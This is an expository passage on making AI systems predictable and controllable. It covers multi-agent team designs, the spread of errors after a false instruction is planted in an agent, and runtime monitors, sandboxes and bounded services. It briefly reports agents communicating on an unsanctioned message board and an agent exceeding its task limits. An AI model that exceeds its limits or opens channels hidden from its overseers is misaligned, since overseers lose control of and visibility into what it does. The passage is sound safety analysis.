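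Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two models' internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar change had a weaker effect on a second task. They suggest that this method could help people study a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, without having to explain the whole model.

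A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. Pythia-70m, the dense model in the comparison that had ordinary training, has about 70 million weights. The model that gave 80 different answers about Feynman has more than 3,000 times as many.

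## Groups of AI agents that work together

The 80 different answers about Feynman came from one model working alone. Developers also build groups in which several AI agents, usually copies of one model, work on a task together. One agent's output can become part of another's input, so a small difference in one answer may change what the whole group does. Predicting the group's behaviour requires knowing how the agents are connected as well as knowing the models.

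### Four topologies

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compare a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work in parallel and send each other nothing. A last step joins their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent called the orchestrator divides the task among the workers, checks their results and combines them. The workers communicate only with the orchestrator.
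- In a decentralised team, every agent can send messages to every other. The agents debate for several rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages directly.

The number of channels grows much faster when all agents can reach one another than when an orchestrator directs them. An orchestrator with n workers needs n channels, whereas n agents that can all reach one another need n(n − 1)/2. When n is 5, the counts are 5 and 10, and when n is 20, they are 20 and 190. Independent agents have no channels between them, which makes their design the most constrained of the four.

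### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues, mainly at Google and MIT, first published their study in December 2025 and later extended it to 260 configurations, each combining a model, a topology and one of six benchmarks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so the agents in a team had to split the budget that a single agent could use alone.

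The table shows the average success rate of single agents and the relative change when a team did the same work. For example, +80.8% means the success rate rose from 35 to 63 per cent.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
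| Workbench | Office work | 63% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Across all benchmarks and topologies, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent. Knowing that a developer has added agents is therefore almost no help in predicting whether the result will improve. The kind of task matters far more. The smaller differences in the last two rows may be noise, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on those benchmarks.

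Records of individual runs suggest why finance and Minecraft gave opposite results. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while a second goes through official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and then crafts the wall. Centralised teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. They used part of their budget on messages about work that a single agent did not need to do.

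Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, illustrates this difference with two calculations. Suppose three separate assessments of a supplier take eight minutes each, and handing out the work and combining the results takes two minutes. Three agents finish in 10 minutes and a single agent in 24. Now suppose that repairing a program takes three steps in a fixed order, at 100 tokens each. A single agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents need two handovers, and if each handover uses 45 tokens, the total is 390. They also risk losing details, because a handover usually passes on a summary of what the previous agent knew. Using three agents for such a task is worthwhile only if one of them has information or abilities that the others lack.

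Simon's idea of near-decomposability can be applied to tasks. The parts of a financial analysis depend only weakly on each other, so a team of agents can work on them separately for a while, but in crafting each step depends on the one before.

Teams also need more turns, each of which uses part of the budget. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 26.1 for decentralised teams, 27.7 for centralised teams and 44.3 for hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

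T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where T is the number of turns and n the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. The average reasoning budget was 4,800 tokens, which would leave a team of ten about 30 tokens per turn, whereas a single agent had nearly 670. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. However, in their own test of larger teams, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and a developer who is willing to pay for a bigger budget can postpone the problem.

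The budgets may also not have been fully equal. Hybrid teams and single agents had nearly the same average success rate, but hybrid teams achieved only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used many more tokens in total, perhaps on messages that did not count as reasoning. If so, the teams had extra computation, and a stricter comparison would probably have been less favourable to them.

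### Forecasting a team's success

Kim and colleagues also tried to predict success rates from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, and measurements of how the team coordinated. Their 20-parameter formula accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on configurations they had not used to fit it.

A much simpler formula, with only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added almost nothing. One likely reason is that Kim and colleagues calculated a single value of each measurement for each topology and used it on every benchmark. Each measurement therefore had only five possible values and could hardly add more information than the name of the topology.

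The formula did better at choosing a topology than at predicting a success rate. It picked the best of the five designs for 87 per cent of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a formula based only on the model's capability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as those used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted that benchmark's success rates poorly. A developer can use the formula to make a reasonable choice of team for a familiar kind of task, but it is a much less reliable guide for a new kind.

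They describe capability saturation as their most robust finding. Once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45 per cent of cases, adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit. The rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Arithmetic explains part of the pattern, because an agent that succeeds 63 per cent of the time can improve by at most 59 per cent in relative terms. This ceiling does not explain why many teams did worse than a single agent, though coordination overhead might.

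The statistical support for saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. It depends on a coefficient that measures how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's score. This coefficient was no longer significant in their strictest test, which accounted for the similarity between results from the same benchmark. The coefficient for the single agent's score itself held up most clearly, but it is positive largely because tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams. The 45 per cent threshold is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb. Decentralised teams on Workbench were an exception to it, improving on a 63 per cent baseline by 5.6 per cent.

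### The cost of missing checks

Kim and colleagues used full records of what the agents wrote and did to estimate how much each topology amplifies errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

The factor of 17.2 for independent agents reflects missing checks rather than free interaction, since these agents do not interact at all. Nobody reads their work before the last step combines it, so a mistake goes straight into the result. All the teams whose agents did communicate had lower factors.

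The frequencies of different faults support this reading. In 24.1 per cent of cases, independent agents overlooked something already established, compared with 11.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent for centralised ones. Interaction also caused faults, such as misunderstood messages and disagreements about who should do what. These were impossible in independent teams, but occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases in centralised teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams, which have the most complicated communication rules.

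The amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams estimates the extra work that errors caused, based on the tokens in the traces. It does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed in about 63 per cent of tasks and single agents in about 53 per cent, a ratio of only 1.2. Once the other variables were in the formula, the amplification factor had no significant effect by itself. It mattered only in combination with the single agent's score, and higher amplification lowered a team's predicted performance more where a single agent already did well.

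As a worked example of why checks matter, suppose five agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability 0.05, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 0.226.

Now add a checker that catches 80 per cent of errors in time to correct them. Each agent's chance of passing on an error falls to 0.01, and the team's chance of failure to

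1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵ = 0.049.

The checker has reduced the failure rate from 22.6 to 4.9 per cent, about the same as for one unchecked agent doing one part.

Kim and colleagues measured a different quantity. Banu proves that, under these assumptions, n unchecked agents can fail at most n times as often as one. A factor of 17.2 is therefore impossible for the small teams in the main experiments, which typically had three agents. Banu uses the published factors only as evidence that centralised checking is better than none, and does not try to derive them from the formula.

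The example also assumes that the agents make errors independently and that the checker is good at finding them. Copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. If all five agents always failed on the same tasks, the unchecked team would fail only 5 per cent of the time, but a checker built from the same model might miss those errors too. If the checker caught only 20 per cent of independent errors, the team would still fail 18.5 per cent of the time.

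Combining different models did not consistently improve performance in a small test of 13 mixed teams by Kim and colleagues. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams did 2 points better, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model in each team.

### Errors that start at the hub

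The checker in the worked example never makes a mistake of its own. If it also spoiled the final result in 5 per cent of cases, the failure rate would rise from 4.9 to 9.7 per cent, because nothing would catch the checker's errors. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) examines what happens when the central agent starts with an error.

They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. Repeating the claim in order to reject it did not count. They describe the spread with a formula similar to those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim after round t. Then

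sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t))],

where the product covers all agents j that send messages to i. Here β is the chance that an agent relying on the claim passes it on to a given recipient in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent abandons it. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one neighbour passes it on.

The fitted β was 0.67 for a centralised topology and 0.37 for a decentralised one, which Xie and colleagues call a mesh. These are rates for a single channel, and a mesh has more channels, so β alone does not determine which topology spreads an error faster. The table gives the formula's predictions, at these rates, for the share of agents in a group of five that will rely on the claim.

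| Where the error starts | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At the hub of a centralised group | 74% | 91% |
| At any agent in a mesh | 49% | 78% |
| At a worker in a centralised group | 33% | 65% |

An error that starts at the hub spreads faster than an error in a mesh, but an error that starts with a worker has to reach the hub before it can spread to other workers.

Xie and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they tested two real centralised frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error planted at the hub reached every agent in both, while one planted at a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. The fitted formula cannot explain these low percentages. Its value of δ for centralised groups is zero, so an agent never gives up an error it has accepted, and the error eventually reaches every agent wherever it starts. In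 practice, the hubs must have held back most of the workers' errors.

This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that orchestrators limit the spread of errors. An orchestrator can filter out other agents' mistakes, but it can also pass its own to the whole team, so the safety of a centralised team depends heavily on where an error begins. The designer therefore knows that the orchestrator needs the most careful check.

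A mesh of agents has no central point, and although false claims spread through it more slowly, this gives little protection. In the two mesh frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, nearly all agents relied on a false claim within about three steps. In five of six frameworks with different topologies, every agent ended up relying on it, even though some frameworks included agents whose job was to review the work.

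These results probably exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. The false claim was in an agent's instructions, which developers train models to follow and which have more authority than a casual error by another agent. The six frameworks also differ in their prompts and division of roles, so topology may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Fifteen levels of delegation

Most comparisons of topologies treat central control and free interaction as two separate designs. In an October preprint, *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to vary the amount of delegation between these two designs. Here "degrees of freedom" means how much the agents may decide for themselves, a looser meaning than the count used in mechanical engineering.

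At level 0, a central controller handles the whole task. It plans the work, chooses a worker for each step and reviews the results. At level 1, the agents handle the whole task without a controller. Whichever agent holds the task can do it, split it or forward it to another agent.

At the levels in between, a coordinator first divides the task into pieces and then sends each piece at random to either the centralised or the decentralised system. Up to level 0.5, the pieces are narrow, and above it they are broader. The probability that a piece goes to the decentralised system is

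q = 2d for 0 < d ≤ 0.5, and q = 2d − 1 for 0.5 < d < 1,

where d is the level. At level 0.2, for example, the pieces are narrow and 40 per cent of them go to the decentralised system. At level 0.7, the share is the same but the pieces are broader.

Peng and colleagues tested fifteen levels with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents throughout. The agents started with different profiles, such as mathematics or language, and kept a record of experience from earlier tasks. The researchers used five reasoning tests and ran one of them with two kinds of earlier experience, which made six settings. They ran every level three times in five settings and twice in the sixth.

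| Setting | Level 0 | Best intermediate level | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 88.7% (level 0.9999) | 95.3% |
| AIME | 61.9% | 66.7% (level 0.6) | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% (level 0.5) | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% (levels 0.25 and 0.5001) | 64.3% |
| R-Bench-T | 55.8% | 73.0% (level 0.5001) | 55.4% |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 41.1% (level 0.0001) | 4.2% |

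An intermediate level had the highest average accuracy in five of the six settings. This is weak evidence for a compromise between control and freedom, because thirteen of the levels tested were intermediate and only two were endpoints. If all fifteen levels were equally good and only chance separated them, an intermediate level would come first with a probability of 13/15, or in 5.2 of six settings on average.

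Chance does not explain all of the results. On R-Bench-T and SMFR, all thirteen intermediate levels beat both endpoints. If the levels were equally good, the endpoints would take the bottom two places about once in 105 times. By contrast, on MMLU-Pro with experience from BBH, the winning level was only 1.5 percentage points ahead of full decentralisation, and results from individual runs overlapped.

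Even where the advantage is real, it may have little to do with mixing the two systems. The coordinator divides the task at every level except the endpoints, and this difference could matter a lot. On BBH, moving from level 0 to level 0.0001 raised accuracy from 21.7 to 75.0 per cent, although the centralised system did practically all the work at both levels. Several of the best intermediate levels also involved little or no mixing. At level 0.5 every piece goes to the decentralised system, and at levels 0.0001 and 0.5001 almost every piece goes to the centralised one. Peng and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gains to mixing. They think dividing the task probably contributed, but could not separate its effect from other changes in how the system ran the task and combined the answers.

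The more relevant result for predictability is that accuracy varied less from run to run when the pieces were narrow. The variance was higher with broad pieces in all six settings, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.0. Peng and colleagues suggest that a broader piece leaves the agents more choices, so a small early difference has more opportunities to change the outcome. However, two or three runs per level give only a rough estimate of variance, and a factor of 1.1 could easily be chance.

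Greater consistency sometimes came with lower average scores. On AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, and on R-Bench-T, broader pieces produced the highest averages. A developer might therefore have to choose between a team that does slightly better on average and one whose performance is easier to predict.

This experiment resembles the test that Buchli and Costa Santini left for later work, and its results showed no single pattern. BBH did best with full delegation, while SMFR did best with almost none. The share of decentralised work drops from all to almost nothing between levels 0.5 and 0.5001, so the levels do not form a smooth scale.

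The agents' earlier experience affected how they organised themselves more than the level of delegation did. Peng and colleagues compared how often the centralised and decentralised systems used each of the five agents, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap). On MMLU-Pro, the difference was 0.583 when the agents' experience came from another test and only 0.015 when it came from MMLU-Pro itself. Someone who knew the topology and the level of delegation but not the group's history would have predicted its division of labour badly. So far, this comparison covers only one test and one model.

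### Conventions and biases of a group

The agents in these teams had a common task. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied what larger groups of language models settle on without a common plan or a central agent. They used a naming game, earlier used to study how human conventions form. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list. Both agents gain if the names match and lose if they differ. Each agent remembers its own recent rounds but cannot see the whole population.

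Over many rounds, each population settled on one name. No agent had proposed it to the group, so this is self-organisation. Populations also favoured some names over others, even when a single agent, tested before playing any rounds, showed no preference. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this bias, because it appeared only in the group.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose agents choose between names A and B, and a new agent picks each half the time. After a match, both agents repeat their choice. After a mismatch, the agent that chose A repeats it with probability 0.7, while the agent that chose B repeats it with probability 0.6. If x is the share of agents choosing A, the share in the next round of a large population is

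x′ = x² + 2x(1 − x)·(0.7 + 0.4)/2 = x + 0.1·x(1 − x).

The first term covers pairs in which both agents chose A. The second covers mismatched pairs, in which the agent that chose A keeps it 70 per cent of the time and the other switches to A 40 per cent of the time. Starting from 50 per cent, A's share rises to 52.5 per cent after one round and reaches 99 per cent after about 45. A tester who looked only at new agents would find them evenly split. The imbalance comes from how the agents react to disagreement, and it grows because each round changes the mix of choices they encounter in the next.

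A tester could find this bias by giving a single agent a history of mismatches, but would need to know which histories to try. A naming game has few possible histories, but agents that exchange long messages can have vastly more, so testing the whole population may be the only practical way to find out what they will settle on. The game also rewards agreement directly, which makes conventions more likely to form than in a group whose members have little reason to agree.

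All of these experiments fix in advance which agents can communicate. In real use, agents can communicate in ways nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate environments communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A calculation that treats agents as independent no longer applies once they have a channel the system's designers did not know about.

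## Proposals to keep AI controllable by limiting what its parts can do

Designers can respond to unplanned channels between agents, such as the message board of July 2026, by setting tighter limits on what AI systems may do. Researchers have proposed limits on a system's behaviour, the conditions under which it stays in control, its tasks and its dealings with other systems. Every such limit has drawbacks, which often fall on people other than those it protects.

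### Proving that a system behaves acceptably

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The seL4 proof has a similar form, but its model covers little more than a processor and its memory.

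Such a proof can rest on a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. As a worked example, suppose a learned controller is emptying a tank 100 cm deep, and the liquid starts 10 cm below the rim. Each minute the level falls by 1 cm with probability 0.6 or rises by 1 cm with probability 0.4. Let x be the distance to the rim in centimetres, and let

B(x) = (2/3)ˣ.

B equals 1 at the rim and is close to zero far below it. Its expected value one minute later is

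0.4·(2/3)ˣ⁻¹ + 0.6·(2/3)ˣ⁺¹ = (2/3)ˣ,

so B does not grow on average. By a standard theorem, the chance that B ever reaches 1 is then at most its starting value, (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. Checking this takes one line of algebra, although a single hour of operation has up to 2⁶⁰ possible histories.

For a more complicated system, finding a function like B by hand is infeasible. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes using AI to search for the function and a small, trusted program to check the result, as Isabelle checks the proofs for seL4.

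The certificate still depends on the world model, so even a correct proof may not apply to the real tank if the model is wrong. If the pump is weaker than the model assumes, so that the level is equally likely to rise or fall, the tank has a 90 per cent chance of overflowing before it empties.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody has an adequate model of the settings where advanced AI could do the most harm. While a tank controller needs a model of liquids and pumps, a chatbot with millions of users would need a model of what those people will do with its answers, and no science provides such a model.

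Supporters reply that a model can be cautious instead of exact. In the example, the verifier could assume only that the probability of a fall is between 0.55 and 0.65. The guaranteed limit on the risk of overflow then rises from 1.7 per cent to about 13 per cent, but it holds for every pump in that range. Ammann also wants monitors that compare observations with the model while the system runs, so that operators learn when the model no longer fits. This reply is good for pumps and power grids, because engineers understand their physics well. It is much weaker for the chatbot, because a range wide enough to include everything its users might do would give a guarantee too weak to be useful.

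### How far proofs about networks reach

Size is another obstacle. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, each either active or inactive, giving up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Their program succeeded because it could rule out most combinations without examining them. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only narrow properties, for example that no very small change to a particular picture will alter its label.

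The model that gave 80 different answers about Feynman is tens of thousands of times as large. A tool that could handle a model of that size would still need a formal definition of a harmless answer, and nobody has written one.

Dalrymple launched a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that would check a system's proof before letting it act. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA has since changed course, partly because AI developed faster than the agency expected.

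In November 2025 the agency stopped a strand of work that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

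ARIA also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. There is good evidence that verification can help with cybersecurity. In an earlier American programme, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter.

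ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on proofs about learned controllers at several universities, including a Birmingham project on the kind of certificate used for the tank. But the programme ends in 2027, and its nearest applications concern the correctness of software and hardware. Proving that software confines an AI agent is much easier than proving that the agent would behave well if it were not confined.

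### A monitor that takes over at the boundary

Engineers can also leave the learned system unverified and instead prove properties of the conditions in which it keeps control. Ammann describes a design, known in aviation and robotics as runtime assurance, in which verifiers certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a whole. Only the monitor and the backup need to be simple enough to verify, so the main controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

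Take a vehicle that a neural network drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², it needs

v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

to stop. The monitor must therefore act before the obstacle is 40 m away, whatever the network intends to do. At every check, the monitor asks whether the vehicle could still stop if the network kept control until the next check and did the worst thing possible. Each practical complication adds to the distance, as these illustrative values show:

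| Assumption, added to those above it | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| The brakes work at once | 40.0 m |
| The network may accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds before the next check | 43.2 m |
| The brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond | 53.4 m |
| The road is wet, which halves the braking | 94.6 m |

The proof assumes nothing about the network except a limit on how fast it can accelerate the vehicle. It also assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and the brakes perform as stated. A monitor always set for a wet road is safer, but in city traffic it would brake so often that the network would hardly drive at all.

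Since 2014 the US Air Force has used a system of this type on F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn. Its designers made it wait until the last moment because a system that interfered with ordinary low flying would annoy pilots, who might switch it off.

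Runtime assurance works in these cases because engineers can measure how close the system is to danger, they know where the limit is, and the backup has an action that is nearly always safe. Many harms from AI agents cannot be measured this way. A message that tricks someone into sending money may differ from an honest reminder only in whether the bill is real, so there is no gradually changing measurement to warn that fraud is approaching. Stopping is not always safe either, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's database may leave it in a worse state than before.

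Designers can instead limit things they can count, such as how much money an agent spends or how many files it deletes. A monitor can enforce these limits exactly, but the agent can do serious harm within them, for example by leaking a password that is only a few characters long.

Another option is an AI monitor that can judge what an action means. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building one called Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports its funding in Canadian dollars. Such a monitor could recognise many more kinds of harm than a spending limit, but nobody can verify it the way an engineer verifies a braking rule.

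Even an accurate monitor could create a lot of work for its operator. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and that the monitor stops 99 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The operator would have to investigate about a hundred false alarms for each real one, or add a second check.

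### Dividing the work into bounded tasks

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed limiting the task each AI system does. He argued that AI could eventually do every kind of intellectual work without any single system that pursued long-term goals of its own. People would instead use many systems that each do a bounded job with limited resources and then finish, which he called comprehensive AI services. For example, one service could produce several designs for a factory, another could look for faults in them, and a person would choose between the results. These services could also develop new AI.

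The plan requires work that can be divided, as in Simon's near-decomposable systems. In the team experiments by Kim and colleagues, dividing the work helped with financial analysis but not with crafting in Minecraft. Those agents all came from the same few general models, so the results are about dividing work, not about specialised systems.

Many critics expect integrated agents to outcompete bounded services. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2016 about systems that only give advice. An agent that acts can gather the data it needs and learn from the results, while waiting for a person's approval slows a system down. Suppose a task has 50 steps of two seconds each, and each approval takes two minutes. An agent that works alone finishes in 100 seconds, but one that needs approval at every step takes 6,100 seconds, 61 times as long.

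Drexler answers that bounded services don't have to be slow or weak. A service can plan ahead and use broad knowledge within its task, and most buyers want the finished design, not a system with plans for what to do afterwards. In the example, approving only the plan and the final result would make the disadvantage much smaller by cutting the total to 340 seconds. That is still more than three times as long as 100 seconds, and the difference could decide the outcome in trading or cyber defence.

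Developments since 2019 partly support both sides. As the critics expected, developers now sell agents that work over many steps with little supervision, but most of these agents still receive a particular task from a user and stop when it is done. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that an agent given a bounded task can still exceed its limits. Drexler's limits therefore need technical enforcement, for example through a sandbox, a closed environment that gives the agent only the files and connections it needs.

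The services may also be less separate than they look. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that developers save money by training one expensive general model and reusing it for many purposes, so a small defect in that model can appear in every use. The service that checks the factory design may then miss the same faults as the service that produced it.

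### Markets and sandboxes for agents

In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, proposed limits on how AI agents deal with one another. They expect agents to trade services and resources on a large scale. They describe the resulting economy by whether people design it or it arises by itself, and by its permeability, meaning how easily transactions inside it can affect the human economy. They expect it to be unplanned and highly permeable unless people intervene.

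They propose designing agent markets deliberately and restricting what can leave them. Agents could bid for scarce resources in auctions, with the same budget for every user's agent, so that a wealthy user with a more capable agent could not simply outbid everyone else. In a second proposal that year, Tomašev and colleagues argued that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Tests of single agents would then miss the most important abilities, so they recommended audit records, reputations and circuit breakers, which halt transactions when something goes wrong.

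As an example of a limited exit, suppose that agents trade in credits and the market's operator converts at most £10,000 of credits into pounds each day. A faulty strategy that spreads to all the agents within an hour could ruin the market inside the sandbox, but the agents could withdraw no more than £10,000 before the next day, which would give people time to find the fault. The same limit would prevent an honest agent from paying a £50,000 invoice.

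Tomašev and colleagues offer designs and arguments, not results from a working agent economy. Financial markets provide some indirect evidence. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive down American share prices within minutes. A Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, after which the contract's price began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling, and some briefly traded for a cent. A brief limit on interaction can therefore stop a spiral without anyone knowing its cause, but only in the part of the market where the limit applies.

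A sandbox has a commercial weakness, because agents are most useful when they can read current websites, send messages and buy things. Users therefore have a reason to ask for more outside connections. Agents can also find ways out that nobody intended, as the OpenAI agents did with their message board. Tomašev and colleagues can reply that partial isolation is still better than none, because an operator can watch one shared gateway more easily than a thousand agents' separate internet connections. Kolt and colleagues similarly expect less severe risks from AI systems with few connections to others. But the gateway becomes a hub, and a fault there could affect every agent.

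### Putting predictability before performance

These proposals differ in what they constrain, but all of them give up some performance. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that developers should generally accept this loss and prioritise predictability. They want to predict whether a system's results will be good, which they call validity, rather than forecast its every action. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, but can leave the choice of manoeuvres to the car.

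Systems that succeed equally often can differ in how predictable their failures are. In one example, six imaginary cars all succeed 62.5 per cent of the time on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. One car does worse as roads become more winding, so a forecaster can predict its failures from that feature alone. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern in either feature. A passenger could use the first car on straight roads and avoid it elsewhere, but would have no good way to decide when to use the other two.

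To measure this, Zhou and colleagues compare forecasts with results. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a car succeeds on 70 per cent of its journeys and nobody can tell which, the best forecast is always 0.7, and the expected score is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

Zhou and colleagues define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected score that any predictor in an allowed family can reach. A predictor that could identify every failure in advance would score 0. Unpredictability therefore depends on which predictors are allowed, so a car may be predictable for a computer with detailed weather data and unpredictable for its passenger. Ashby's two observers of the same machine differed in a similar way.

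Suppose one car fails without warning on 10 of 10,000 journeys. Another would fail on 1,000, but a reliable predictor identifies all of these beforehand, and the car refuses them. The second car performs far worse on average but causes no accidents. It is the better choice if the refused passengers can take a train, but if the vehicles are ambulances, it leaves 1,000 patients without transport to avoid 10 failures. Zhou and colleagues argue convincingly that predictability is valuable when all else is equal, but their stronger claim that it should come before performance depends on how much harm a refusal does.

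High predictability also doesn't mean that a system works well. In another of their examples, software sends complaints to one of five departments. A version that always picks a wrong department has a validity of 0 and a predictability of 1. They give a version that picks at random a predictability of 0.20, but by their own definition it should be 0.80, since a forecaster who always expected a mistake would be right four times out of five. They deal with bad but predictable systems by restricting use to conditions where average validity is above one threshold and forecasting error is below another.

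This restriction works only while the predictor remains accurate. A predictor trained on past journeys may be wrong about a new kind of road. Li and colleagues made a predictor fail in much the same way by adding random tokens to their questions. A person ready to take over helps only if they can tell in time when the car will fail. Zhou and colleagues warn that human oversight without this knowledge can create a false sense of security.

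### Governing without a reliable forecast

Kolt and colleagues, by contrast, expect that neither engineers nor governments will be able to forecast what AI systems can do or what harm they will cause. In late 2024, for instance, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark. Earlier models had solved 2 per cent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected that AI would be unable to solve the problems for several years.

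They also expect AI systems to change the conditions a forecast assumes. A program that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those payments become data for its next predictions. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which leaves out much of what makes connected systems dangerous.

Their first recommendation is to act early and on a large scale, even with incomplete information. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease spreads. If infections double every four days, a government that waits 20 days for better data faces an outbreak 32 times as large. They add that manual oversight may be too slow for systems with very many users, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks.

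Kolt and colleagues also want rules that change as regulators learn, and risk thresholds suited to complex systems. But adaptable rules are also easy to revoke. One of their examples is the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which the next president revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has procedures for changing its list of high-risk uses, but they say it is unclear what information would lead to a change. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because a rule that tried to anticipate every situation would also fail.

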